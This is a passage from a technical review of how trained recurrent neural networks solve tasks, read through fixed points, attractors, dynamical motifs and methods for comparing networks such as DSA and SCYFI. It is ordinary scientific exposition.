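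For example, if "good" normally adds 1 and "not" creates a displacement that subtracts 2 from it, "not good" adds $-1$. If the displacement has halved by the time the network reads "good", then "good" adds nothing. In the trained GRU, the displacements lay almost entirely in a plane, with average time constants of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. A displacement in the slower direction halves in about three words. The faster direction matters for phrases like "zero stars" and "five stars", in which the modifier is right next to the word it affects.

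To test whether the network depends on this mechanism, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the state's component in the three main modifier directions after every word. The network still added up positive and negative words, but it no longer responded to "not" or "extremely". Its accuracy on the test reviews fell by about as much as when they shuffled the words. Removing three random directions made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that these directions carry most of what the network gains from word order.

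A word's position in the review also mattered a little. The network's starting state lies far from the line and acts like an intensifier, which gives the opening words extra weight. Removing the starting state's modifier component reduced the number of correct answers on the test set by 68, or 0.17%. Words at the end also count for more, because part of each word's effect on the output fades over about 50 words, and the review ends before theirs has faded. Adding 50 blank words to every review lowered the number of correct answers by 20.

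Maheswaranathan and Sussillo then added these effects to a bag-of-words model. On Yelp, the basic model scored 93.57% and the GRU 95.84%. Letting 400 modifier words temporarily change the values of later words raised the basic model's score to 95.40%. Treating beginnings and endings separately raised it to 95.63%, closing about 90% of the gap to the GRU. On IMDB, the extended model scored 90.75%, compared with 89.63% for the GRU and 91.59% for an LSTM. Using an explanation to build a simpler model with nearly the same accuracy tests it more rigorously than plotting fixed points does, although models with similar accuracy can still make different mistakes.

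### More than two classes

With two classes, a network needs only one running total, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. In 2021, Kyle Aitken and colleagues, including Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, found that for $N$ unordered classes, such as subjects of news articles, the slow states form a *simplex* with $N-1$ dimensions. A simplex is a line segment in one dimension, a triangle in two and a tetrahedron in three. Here, each corner corresponds to a class.

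The number $N-1$ arises because a classifier chooses by comparing the scores it computes for each class, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the choice. A network that sorts articles into sport, politics and science could keep three totals, but it only needs the differences between them, which two numbers can record. A word like "goalkeeper" moves the state towards the sport corner of the triangle.

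Ordered classes need fewer dimensions. For reviews with one to five stars, Aitken and colleagues found a plane instead of the four-dimensional simplex that five unrelated classes would give. A simple statistical model shows why two numbers can suffice. Relabel the ratings as $k = -2, -1, 0, 1, 2$, and suppose that each word has a value $v$ and that the words in a review with rating $k$ have values scattered around $k$ in a bell curve of unit variance. Apart from terms that are the same for every rating, the log-probability of $n$ words is then

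$$k\,S - \tfrac12 k^2 n ,$$

where $S$ is the sum of their values. The network only has to keep $S$ and $n$. Three informative words with values 1, 0 and 1 give $S = 2$ and $n = 3$, and the score is highest at $k = 1$, which is four stars.

Aitken and colleagues could predict the dimension and shape of the slow states from word counts in the training data, before looking inside any network. That makes the simplex a real prediction, but also means its geometry largely reflects the dataset.

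### Intent detection

Voice assistants must work out what a user wants, such as a weather forecast or a song. SNIPS, a standard dataset for this task, has seven equally common intents, so the simplex result predicts six dimensions. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* reports that small networks often used fewer dimensions without losing accuracy, and that they had isolated attractors and saddles rather than a simplex of slow states. One GRU with ten units had five attractors, and another with sixteen had three.

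Yet the final states of the test sentences formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent, and each cluster lay in the output layer's readout direction for that intent. The network has only three attractors, so the seven intents can't each have their own. The sentences are short, and the network answers as soon as the last word arrives, so its state doesn't have to settle first. The study leaves the role of the attractors and their basins to future work. Until someone tests that role, the clusters explain the network's answers better than its fixed points do.

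In an extended version, *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) added ATIS, an imbalanced dataset of questions about air travel. Nearly 74% of its examples have the intent "flight". They trained a GRU with 64 units and analyzed the 16 intents that occurred in both the training and the test data. The network's states varied in nine dimensions, fewer than the 15 that a simplex would need. Common intents had separate clusters, while most rare ones shared one dense region.

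Overall accuracy was 93.7%, but always answering "flight" would have scored about 71%. The network never correctly identified "meal", which had only six training examples. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish such cases, where no cluster forms, from cases where a cluster forms but the output layer fails to pick it out. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the output layer's direction for that intent was poorly aligned with it, and the network recognized only a quarter of them. Retraining the output layer might fix the second problem but not the first. The evidence for this distinction is thin because the test set had only eight questions about flight numbers.

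### Many tasks in one network

Each of these networks performed only one task. In 2019 Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 related laboratory tasks, like those neuroscientists give to animals. They found clusters of units that were active in tasks that shared a component, such as memory. Silencing a cluster impaired the tasks with that component and left others intact. It remained unclear why the damage was so selective.

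In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) looked for the answer in the fixed points of networks trained on 15 such tasks. A *rule* input specified the task, a *stimulus* input gave one or two directions on a circle, and a *fixation* input signaled that the network should wait. When the fixation input switched off, the network had to respond with a direction.

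Apart from noise, the inputs changed only when one period of a task gave way to the next. Driscoll and colleagues could therefore treat every period as a separate system with a frozen input and its own fixed points. In a task called MemoryPro, the network has to remember a direction and later respond with it. In a network trained only on this task, the four periods worked as follows:

1. Before the stimulus, the state rests at a fixed point in the middle of a ring of slow points.
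2. The stimulus creates a new fixed point whose position depends on the direction shown, and the state moves towards it.
3. When the stimulus disappears, the inputs are the same as in the first period, so the fixed points are too. But the state now starts from a different place and settles on the ring, at a point that encodes the direction.
4. When the fixation input switches off, the ring tilts in state space. Until then, differences in position around it had no effect on the output. Now they do, and the network responds.

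A ring like this is called a *ring attractor*. It is a line attractor closed into a loop, which suits a circular quantity such as direction. The third period also shows that fixed points alone don't determine what a network does, because the same set of fixed points was used for both waiting and remembering.

### Morphing one input into another

Is the ring in the response period the same as the one in the memory period, or a new one that happens to look similar? Driscoll and colleagues answered this by mixing the two inputs,

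$$u(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{memory}} + \alpha\,u_{\text{response}} ,$$

and searching for fixed points again as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05. If a fixed point moves smoothly from one end to the other without disappearing or changing stability, they count it as shared.

The one-unit network with $w = 1.1$ from the first section illustrates both outcomes. As its input rises from 0 to 0.1, the attractor at $+0.50$ moves smoothly to $0.70$, so the two inputs share it. They do not share the attractor at $-0.50$, because it merges with the unstable fixed point and both vanish when the input reaches about 0.02.

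The MemoryPro network had a ring at every mixture. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable piece of dynamics a *dynamical motif*, meaning the fixed points for a given input and the motion around them. They next trained a network on MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the latter of which requires a response in the direction opposite the stimulus. By gradually changing one rule input into the other, they found that both tasks used the same ring. During the stimulus, the network had two attractors with an unstable point between them. Changing the rule moved the unstable point slightly, so the same stimulus sent the network's state to a different attractor and from there to the opposite side of the ring.

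The networks trained on all 15 tasks also reused motifs across tasks. They used the same ring for several tasks that required remembering a direction, and the same two point attractors for two tasks that required remembering a category, such as which half of the circle a direction fell in. During the stimulus, these category tasks also shared an unstable point, which pushed the state away from the category boundary. Much larger networks trained without noise reused motifs too, so a shortage of units does not explain the sharing.

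Other tasks did not appear to share a motif. DelayAnti requires a delayed response in the direction opposite the stimulus, and ReactPro requires an immediate response in the same direction. Morphing between their rule inputs during the stimulus made the relevant fixed point jump to a distant location. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that a different path between the two inputs might have avoided the jump, so this method can establish that two tasks share a motif but can't rule it out. A smooth path is also limited evidence on its own, because the network never received the intermediate inputs in training. The lesions and the learning experiments test more directly whether tasks share motifs.

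### Lesions and fast learning

Driscoll and colleagues chose which units to silence by measuring how much each unit's activity varied with the stimulus in every period of every task, and grouping units with similar profiles. In one 128-unit network, they silenced six groups in turn, sometimes treating two neighbouring clusters as one group.

Silencing a cluster active during delayed responses impaired only the tasks with such responses. In MemoryPro, the state still moved to about the same fixed point during the stimulus, but the ring hardly tilted towards the output during the response. Silencing a cluster involved in the "anti" tasks disrupted MemoryAnti and left the fixed points for MemoryPro almost unchanged. The damage Yang and colleagues saw was therefore selective because each cluster supported particular fixed points that only some tasks used.

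This depends on the units' activation function. The clusters of units appeared in networks whose activity could not be negative. Networks with tanh units grouped the tasks similarly, but their motifs were spread across many units, so no cluster corresponded to a motif. For those networks, one would have to remove directions in state space, as Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did with modifier words. Even in the networks with clusters, the boundaries between clusters depend on an arbitrary threshold.

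If motifs are reusable parts, a network that already has the right ones should learn a new combination quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on various sets of tasks and froze their weights. They then trained the networks on MemoryAnti by adjusting only the weights from a new rule input for that task, one per unit. Because nothing else changed, the networks could not forget their earlier tasks.

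| Earlier training | Learning MemoryAnti |
|---|---|
| All 14 other tasks | Fast |
| DelayAnti and MemoryPro | About as fast |
| DelayPro and MemoryPro | Slow and variable |
| None | Much slower, or failed |

DelayAnti supplies the reversal and MemoryPro the memory, and training on these two tasks first helped as much as training on all fourteen. Networks that had never learned a reversal could still learn one through the rule input alone, and they reused the ring for memory. Across the full set, most tasks benefited from earlier training, at least at first. Two tasks that required comparing a pair of stimuli had little in common with the rest, and networks learned them less well through the rule input alone than by training all their weights. Together with the lesions, these results are good evidence that the motifs are functional parts of these networks and not just a convenient description.

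### Tasks that suit the method

The researchers chose tasks that suit fixed-point analysis. Classifying sentiment or topic mainly requires counting evidence, which a line attractor or simplex does well, and the modifiers adjust the count for only a few words. Predicting the next word, as language models do, depends far more on word order, so success with reviews is weak evidence that the same analysis would work there.

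In the multi-task networks, constant inputs make it possible to divide a trial into self-contained systems. Driscoll and colleagues caution that fixed points may not capture the dynamics of tasks that have continuously changing input, such as tracking a moving target, or that require the network to generate a complex pattern. They also found no limit cycles in their 15 tasks, although limit cycles control the timing of responses in other networks.

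## 2019–2026: whether networks trained on the same task share a solution

Most of the explanations so far come from one trained network or a handful. If a network trained from different random initial weights solved the same task differently, each explanation would apply to one network rather than to the task in general. This matters especially to neuroscientists, who use trained networks to predict how a brain might solve a task.

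### 2,880 networks per task

In the same year as their work on reviews, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues published *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They trained networks on the flip-flop, sine-wave and context tasks. The networks covered every combination of four architectures (vanilla, update gate, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), three sizes (64, 128 and 256 units) and four strengths of a penalty on large weights. They tuned the training settings for each of these 96 configurations and trained each one from 30 random starts, giving 2,880 networks per task.

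They first compared the geometry of the networks' activity. For each pair of networks, they reduced the states to their main directions and found the linear transformations that best correlated the two sets. The networks clustered by architecture and activation function on all three tasks. On the context task, a trained tanh network correlated better with untrained networks than with a trained ReLU network. This is another reason to be cautious when a network's activity resembles a brain recording.

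### From fixed points to a graph

For the flip-flop task, Maheswaranathan and colleagues also turned each network's fixed points into a *transition graph*, with one node per fixed point. For each fixed point, they started the network 100 times from states slightly displaced from it. They weighted the arrow from one fixed point to another by the fraction of runs that went from the first to the second.

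Three separate copies of the earlier one-unit network with $w = 1.1$ make an idealized three-bit memory. Each unit has fixed points at $-0.50$, $0$ and $+0.50$, so the full network has 27.

| Units at 0 | Fixed points | Growing modes | Where a small random displacement leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | Back to the same memory |
| 1 | 12 | 1 | One of 2 memories, probability ½ each |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | One of 4 memories, probability ¼ each |
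| 3 | 1 | 3 | One of 8 memories, probability ⅛ each |

The eight memories are at the corners of a cube, and the other points are at the middles of its edges and faces and at its centre. The trained networks had a similar layout, with saddles between the memories that had one, two or three growing modes.

To compare two graphs, the researchers wrote each as a matrix of transition probabilities and measured the distance between the matrices. They matched the nodes by sorting the fixed points according to the network's output at each one. The matrix does not record how far apart the points are, so stretching or bending the cube leaves it unchanged. By this measure, the networks were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

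The results for the other tasks were more mixed. Every architecture produced sine waves by the mechanism that Sussillo and Barak had found, although LSTMs with ReLU units failed to train and were left out. On the context task, all architectures had approximate line attractors, but graphs linking neighbouring points along these lines still clustered by activation function. The vanilla networks integrated evidence with a single mode, while the gated networks used many.

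The main weakness is that matrices of different sizes cannot be compared in this way. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore discarded the networks, fewer than 10% of the total, whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. These networks were the most likely to have a different solution, although some may only have looked unusual because the search missed a fixed point. The study is good evidence that most networks share a layout on these tasks, but it can't establish that all do.

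### One task, several solutions

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, found much more variety on tasks that leave the network more freedom. In the simplest task, a two-unit network has to move its state from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ in ten time units. They trained 10,000 of these networks from random weights. Some developed an attractor near the target, and others a limit cycle that passed near it. In a third group, the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

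A linear version with two steps shows how such differences arise. One solution rotates the state by 45° at each step. Reversing the sign of every weight gives another solution, which rotates the state by 135° in the opposite direction.

| Step | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| 1 | $(0.71, 0.71)$ | $(-0.71, -0.71)$ |
| 2 (end of training trial) | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
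| 3 | $(-0.71, 0.71)$ | $(0.71, -0.71)$ |

Both networks have zero training error, but their states are opposite one step later. Turner and colleagues show that the solutions to this linear problem lie on separate branches, so the initial weights largely determine which kind of solution training produces.

They then trained 400 vanilla networks, with 20 to 50 units each, on each of three larger tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses, called Ready and Set, 20 to 50 steps apart, and has to respond when the same interval has passed after Set. One network used the same path through state space to time both intervals. Ready started a countdown from the longest interval, and Set moved the state back to an earlier point on the path. If Set came too late, the countdown finished and the network responded before Set arrived. Another network timed the two intervals in different parts of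 state space, and its state entered a limit cycle if Set never came.

These differences were visible in the networks' activity on ordinary training trials. Others appeared only on unfamiliar inputs. For example, networks differed in whether a Set pulse delivered after the response triggered a second response. In a task that required comparing two pulses, some networks stored the size of the first pulse at a slow point and others in a limit cycle.

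Timing depends on how the state moves before it settles, so a graph of fixed points would miss much of the mechanism. Turner and colleagues instead built graphs from groups of states that gave the same output and had the same past and future under the task's possible inputs. Four such graphs described 93% of the 400 networks trained on the Ready-Set task. A classifier could partly predict a network's graph from its activity on training trials, which is useful because experimenters can rarely observe a brain's long-run behaviour.

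The architecture also affected which solution a network found. The most common type of solution among GRUs did not occur in any of the 400 vanilla networks. But on the context task, Turner and colleagues found only differences of degree, in line with the 2019 study. They suggest that the 2019 tasks produced more uniform solutions because those tasks require an informative output at every moment, whereas their own require one only at the end of a trial. This is plausible, since a network has more ways to reach an answer that it doesn't have to output early, but they did not test it directly.

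### Dynamical similarity analysis

A transition graph requires fixed points that researchers can find and match between networks. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed *dynamical similarity analysis* (DSA), which works from recorded activity alone. It has four steps:

1. Record the states of both networks as they run.
2. Combine each state with several earlier ones into one long vector. This is called a *delay embedding*.
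3. Reduce the vectors to a chosen number of dimensions, and fit a matrix $A$ that predicts each vector from the one before it.
4. Compare the two matrices after rotating or reflecting one of them to match the other as closely as possible.

In symbols, the distance between the two networks is

$$d(A_x, A_y) = \min_C \lVert A_x - C A_y C^{-1} \rVert ,$$

where $C$ ranges over all rotations and reflections, and the double bars denote the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

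An oscillation $x(t) = \cos\theta t$ illustrates why the earlier states are needed. Its present value does not determine the next one, because it could be rising or falling. Two successive values are enough:

$$x(t+1) = 2\cos\theta \; x(t) - x(t-1), \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cos\theta & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The eigenvalues of $A$ are $e^{\pm i\theta}$, so the matrix captures the frequency. An oscillation with twice the amplitude traces a larger loop but gives the same matrix. A nonlinear network generally has no exact linear description of finite size, but a matrix fitted to enough delays can predict its activity well.

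Ostrow and colleagues applied Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA) to 240 flip-flop networks, using 75 delays and 100-by-100 matrices. A geometric comparison again separated the networks by architecture. Under DSA, the distances between networks were close to zero, and a classifier could barely identify the architecture from them.

They also tested DSA on three kinds of simulated noisy network: one with two attractors, one with a line attractor and one with a single attractor. They adjusted the inputs to the last two so that all three had indistinguishable average trajectories. A geometric comparison of these averages could not tell the three kinds apart, but DSA could, because noise repeatedly pushes the state off its average path and each kind of network responds differently.

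### What DSA gets wrong

DSA is meant to detect whether two systems are *conjugate*. This means that a one-to-one relabelling $h$ of the states, continuous in both directions, turns the trajectories of one system into those of the other:

$$h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) .$$

Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object that this relabelling need not correspond to a rotation of the fitted matrices. Take the motion-context matrix from the selection-vector example and a simpler matrix with the same eigenvalues:

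$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two systems are conjugate because slanting the coordinate axes turns one into the other. No rotation or reflection can do this, so the DSA distance between their matrices is about 0.77 instead of zero.

Godara and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. They compared ten versions of the map $x \to kx(1-x)$ with relabelled copies. Relabelling should not have changed the pattern of distances, but under the strongest relabelling the correlation between DSA's new and original distances was below 0.5. They also describe two systems that are not conjugate even though their exact, infinite-dimensional linear descriptions match after a generalized rotation. The size of a DSA distance therefore does not establish whether two systems are conjugate.

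Ostrow and colleagues had already suggested allowing any invertible matrix $C$ when conjugacy is the only concern. This would correct the two-matrix example, but many invertible matrices do not correspond to any relabelling of states. Godara and colleagues propose a method that considers only matrices derived from relabellings. It worked much better in their tests, but they gave it a family of relabellings that included the correct one. For a trained network with hundreds of units, nobody knows such a family in advance. The method in *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) instead learns a smooth relabelling that aligns two systems' velocities, but it requires a model of each system's equations as well as its activity.

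Conjugacy is also a loose standard for networks that store memories. The maps $y \to 0.5y$ and $y \to 0.99y$ are conjugate because replacing each positive $y$ with $y^{0.0145}$, and treating negative values symmetrically, turns the first into the second. But only the second can hold a value through a 20-step task. DSA distinguishes the two maps because their eigenvalues differ.

A separate problem is that DSA ignores inputs. The matrices for the two contexts in the selection-vector example are reflections of each other:

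$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = C \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} C^{-1}, \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Their DSA distance is zero, although one keeps motion and erases colour while the other does the opposite. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by also fitting a matrix for the effect of the input and requiring the same rotation to align both matrices. The reflection above would exchange the motion and colour inputs, so the new method would detect the difference. It requires the true inputs or a reasonable substitute. By this measure, among networks trained by reinforcement learning, those that performed well resembled one another more than those that performed poorly did.

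DSA is also slow, and its result depends on the number of dimensions the analyst keeps. Keeping too many can add spurious modes, and keeping too few can remove real ones. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) chooses this number automatically and speeds up the search for the best rotation. It keeps the restriction to approximate rotations, so Godara and colleagues' objection still applies.

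### What makes solutions more alike

Researchers use the term *solution degeneracy* for the variety among networks that perform a task equally well. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied it in 3,400 vanilla networks trained on flip-flop memory, sine waves, a comparison of two pulses, and tracking a position from movement signals. They typically trained 50 networks from different random weights under the same conditions, and measured how much these varied in three ways:

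- *Behaviour:* the spread in the networks' errors when the trial, or the delay between two pulses, was twice as long as in training.
- *Dynamics:* the average DSA distance between pairs of networks.
- *Weights:* the average distance between recurrent weight matrices, after renumbering the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible.

| What increased | Behaviour | Dynamics | Weights |
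|---|---|---|---|
| Task complexity | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Network size | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring low-rank or sparse weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made the tasks more complex by adding input and output channels, lengthening a delay or requiring an extra output. For example, networks that compared two pulses also had to report the size of the difference, and they developed additional line attractors to do so. As the tasks became harder, the networks' dynamics became more alike because fewer solutions could work. Their weights diverged, partly because training had to move them farther from their random starting values.

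*Feature learning* is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal activity instead of relying on patterns present before training. Increasing it made the networks' dynamics more alike on training trials but their errors on longer trials more varied. The researchers suspect overfitting. They held feature learning constant when measuring the effect of network size, because larger networks otherwise tend to change less during training, which can make their dynamics more varied.

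The behavioural measure compares only the size of the errors, so two networks that failed in opposite ways could count as alike. The measure of dynamics has the same problems as DSA, but they matter less for comparing trends than for deciding whether two particular networks share a mechanism.

Even when the dynamics are fairly constrained, a task can leave room for several mechanisms. For *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks to switch among four frequency bands in response to brief pulses. They scored only the average activity of all the units, so each network was free to produce the rhythms in its own way. They found three mechanisms for changing the rhythm:

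- A different group of units becomes active.
- The average activity level shifts, which moves the state near a different unstable fixed point and changes the frequency.
- The units change their timing relative to one another, so that some oscillations cancel in the average and others reinforce each other.

The mechanism for a given pair of rhythms varied between training runs, but in all 20 networks the slowest rhythm relied on a separate group of units.

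Networks may also reach similar solutions because the training method favors them, not because the task requires them. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes training networks one after another and penalizing each if its activity could be linearly predicted from that of earlier ones. The later networks solved standard neuroscience tasks by storing information in patterns of activity that changed over time, instead of in fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. They sometimes did better than ordinary networks on difficult inputs outside the training set. This is strong evidence that attractors are not the only possible solution, even where ordinary training nearly always produces them.

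### Which differences matter

Whether two networks share a solution therefore depends on which differences one counts. Flip-flop networks mostly have the same layout of fixed points. Networks trained on the Ready-Set task can produce the same output on every training trial and still respond differently to a late pulse. The effect of feature learning also shows that networks with more similar dynamics during training do not necessarily behave more similarly outside it.

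Networks with the same layout of fixed points can also respond differently to a push. One example is the one-unit network with $w = 1.1$ and a copy that adds a constant bias of 0.01 inside the tanh.

| | Lower attractor | Unstable point | Upper attractor | Result of pushing the state up by 0.4 from the lower attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | $-0.50$ | $0$ | $0.50$ | Returns to the lower attractor |
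| Bias of 0.01 | $-0.45$ | $-0.10$ | $0.54$ | Moves to the upper attractor |

The two networks have the same transition graph, and their dynamics between the attractors are conjugate. But the push leaves the first network at $-0.10$, below its unstable point, and the second at $-0.05$, above its unstable point. A relabelling of states that matches the two networks also changes the size of the push, but an experimenter applies the same push to both.

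The same problem arises in more dimensions for context-dependent networks, which can share a line attractor for each context and still process a pulse differently, as in the rats and engineered networks that Pagan and colleagues studied. A shared line attractor is therefore enough to support a claim about how networks store evidence, but predicting the effect of stimulating particular neurons also requires knowing the selection vectors and the boundaries between basins.

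## 2018–2025: exact fixed points, basin boundaries and slow manifolds

A search for low-speed states can miss some fixed points. It also doesn't show where the boundary between two basins lies, or how the state moves far from all the points found. Researchers have since addressed these problems either by studying networks whose equations have a convenient form or by fitting a simpler model to an ordinary network.

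### Reducing a network to one equation

Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic (2017), in *Linking connectivity, dynamics and computations in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, add random weights to a *low-rank* matrix, one built from a few pairs of vectors. The simplest case has no random weights and a single pair, $m$ and $n$, so that the weight from unit $j$ to unit $i$ is $m_i n_j / N$. With no input, the network's flow is

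$$\dot x_i = -x_i + m_i \Big( \frac1N \sum_j n_j \tanh x_j \Big) .$$

The quantity in brackets is the same for every unit, so the connections can only push the state along $m$. Any other part of the state decays as $e^{-t}$, which leaves $x = \kappa m$ for some number $\kappa$. Substituting this and dividing by $m_i$ gives

$$\dot\kappa = -\kappa + \frac1N \sum_j n_j \tanh(m_j \kappa) .$$

Once the state has reached the line, one equation therefore describes a network of any size exactly. When $\kappa$ is small, $\tanh(m_j\kappa)$ is close to $m_j\kappa$, so $\kappa$ grows if the overlap $\frac1N\sum_j m_j n_j$ is greater than 1 and decays if it is less than 1.

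For example, let $m$ be a pattern $p$ of $+1$s and $-1$s, and let $n$ be $1.5\,p$. The equation becomes $\dot\kappa = -\kappa + 1.5\tanh\kappa$, which has an unstable point at 0 and attractors at about $\pm1.29$. The network stores $p$ and $-p$, as a Hopfield network with a single pattern does. A constant input $i\,p$ changes the last term to $1.5\tanh(\kappa + i)$. If $i$ is greater than about 0.21, the negative attractor disappears and the state moves to the positive one, so a long enough input sets the memory.

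Each further pair of vectors adds another equation. Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic found that two pairs are enough for the context-dependent task of the monkey study. They also showed analytically that, in large networks, the random weights spread activity into other directions and reduce the size of $\kappa$. If these weights are strong enough, activity becomes chaotic, though it may still fluctuate around one of two opposite patterns.

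### Does training produce low-rank networks?

Training normally changes every weight, so the theory would be of limited use if trained networks did not resemble low-rank ones. In *The interplay between randomness and structure during learning in RNNs* (2020), Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues tested this with 256-unit networks trained on two-bit memory, the context task and a comparison of two pulses. They subtracted the initial weights from the final ones and replaced the difference with its best approximation of rank 1, 2, 3 and so on. On average, a rank between 2 and 10 was enough to bring the error below 5% of its starting value.

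Tasks with few inputs and outputs tend to produce low-rank changes to the recurrent weights, and a linear network illustrates why. Suppose a constant input enters through the vector $m$, and a vector $w$ reads out the answer. If the recurrent weights start at zero, the first gradient step changes them by a multiple of $w m^{\mathsf T}$, which has rank one however many units there are. Later steps add only other combinations of the same two vectors.

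But when Schuessler and colleagues shuffled the initial random weights and kept the learned change, performance fell sharply unless those weights were very weak. So the learned change depends on the particular random weights it was added to, whereas Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic's theory assumes that the two are unrelated. A low-rank change is good evidence that the task needs few dimensions, but it doesn't make the one-equation reduction valid for the trained network.

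*Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (Krause, Cook and colleagues, 2022) approximated the whole weight matrix instead of the change in weights. In one 100-unit network trained on the context task, matching the original performance required the 88 largest components. Adding the 61st component made the network worse, because it slightly altered the state's motion near the start of a trial and sent it to the wrong choice.

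They then ranked directions by how much removing each one changed the network's next step at states it visits during the task, and the top 15 were enough. The size of a component of the weight matrix is therefore a poor guide to its importance, and a network can need only a few directions of a matrix that looks high-dimensional.

### When low-rank networks have high-dimensional activity

The reduction to a few equations also depends on the input. Wan and Rosenbaum (2025), in *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, study linear networks in which each unit receives independent fluctuating input. Their first example has weights $-10\,uu^{\mathsf T}$ plus weaker random weights, where $u$ is a vector of length 1. The activity varied least along $u$, the direction in which one might expect it to mostly lie.

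Without the random weights, the network's response $z$ to a constant input $x$ satisfies $z = -10\,u(u\cdot z) + x$ at rest. The network therefore suppresses an input of size 1 along $u$, the direction that dominates its connections, to a response of $1/11$, while an input of size 1 at right angles to $u$ produces a response of 1.

If the weights are $-10\,uv^{\mathsf T}$ instead, with $v$ at right angles to $u$, an input of size 1 along $v$ produces a response of $-10$ along $u$. In Wan and Rosenbaum's simulation of this second network, more than 40% of the variance lay in a single direction. Both networks have the same dominant singular value, so the strength of the low-rank part doesn't determine the dimension of the activity. Their analysis shows that responses to high-dimensional input remain high-dimensional when the dominant part of the weight matrix has a component that reads from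 and writes to the same directions.

The result applies near a stable fixed point with no very slow modes. This condition excludes line attractors, so the result doesn't undermine the low-dimensional accounts of integration and memory. But it means that low-dimensional activity in a laboratory task may partly reflect the task's few inputs.

### Solving one linear region at a time

A different restriction, to *piecewise-linear* networks, lets one calculate fixed points instead of searching for them numerically. Each unit in such a network uses a ReLU or another function made of straight pieces. As long as no unit crosses zero, the whole network is linear, and one can solve for its fixed point exactly. The solution is a fixed point of the original network only if it lies in the region where those linear equations apply.

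The one-unit network $z \to 0.5z + \max(0,z) + h$ has two regions. For $z \le 0$ its slope is 0.5 and the fixed-point equation gives $z = 2h$. For $z > 0$ its slope is 1.5 and the equation gives $z = -2h$.

| $h$ | Solution for $z \le 0$ | Solution for $z > 0$ | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | $-2$, valid and stable | $2$, valid and unstable | Settles at $-2$ from any start below 2, and grows without limit from any start above 2 |
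| $1$ | $2$, outside its region | $-2$, outside its region | Has no fixed point and grows without limit |

A solution outside its region is called *virtual*. As $h$ rises from $-1$ to $1$, the stable and unstable points meet at $z = 0$ when $h = 0$, and then both become virtual.

With $M$ units there are $2^M$ regions, since each unit can be above or below zero. That is about a million for 20 units and $10^{30}$ for 100, so trying them all soon becomes impossible. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, search a small fraction of them with an algorithm called SCYFI:

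1. Pick a region at random and solve its linear equations.
2. If the solution lies in that region, record it as a fixed point and start again.
3. If it is virtual, move to the region that contains it and solve the equations there.
4. After a set number of unsuccessful moves, start again from another random region.

In the one-unit network with $h = 1$, the solution for each of the two regions lies in the other, so the search alternates between them until it reaches its limit. Because the search has tried every region, its failure proves that this network has no fixed point. In a large network, an unsuccessful search does not rule out a fixed point.

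SCYFI also finds *cycles*, in which the network returns to the same state after $k$ steps. An exhaustive search would consider about $2^{Mk}$ sequences of regions, but in tests with two-unit networks, the number SCYFI tried grew roughly in proportion to $k$. To test larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues built systems with a known fixed point, and in realistic cases the number of regions searched grew no faster than a power of $M$. Each point SCYFI finds is exact, and enough restarts will almost surely find them all, but it is not known in general how many are needed.

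Low-rank networks offer a stronger guarantee. In a rank-one network, every fixed point lies on the line along $m$, and each unit crosses its threshold at most once along that line, so the $N$ units divide it into at most $N+1$ regions. In a rank-two network, $N$ lines divide a plane into at most $1 + N + N(N-1)/2$ regions, which is 5,051 for 100 units. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* extends this argument to any rank $R$ and proves that solving on the order of $N^R$ small linear systems finds every fixed point. This is practical only for very low ranks, because with 256 units and rank 10 the bound is above $10^{17}$.

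### What causes the loss to jump

Because SCYFI is fast, Eisenmann and colleagues could run it repeatedly during training and watch fixed points and cycles appear or vanish. Doya had explained in 1992 why the training loss might jump at a bifurcation, but researchers had lacked a practical way to identify which bifurcation was responsible in a large network.

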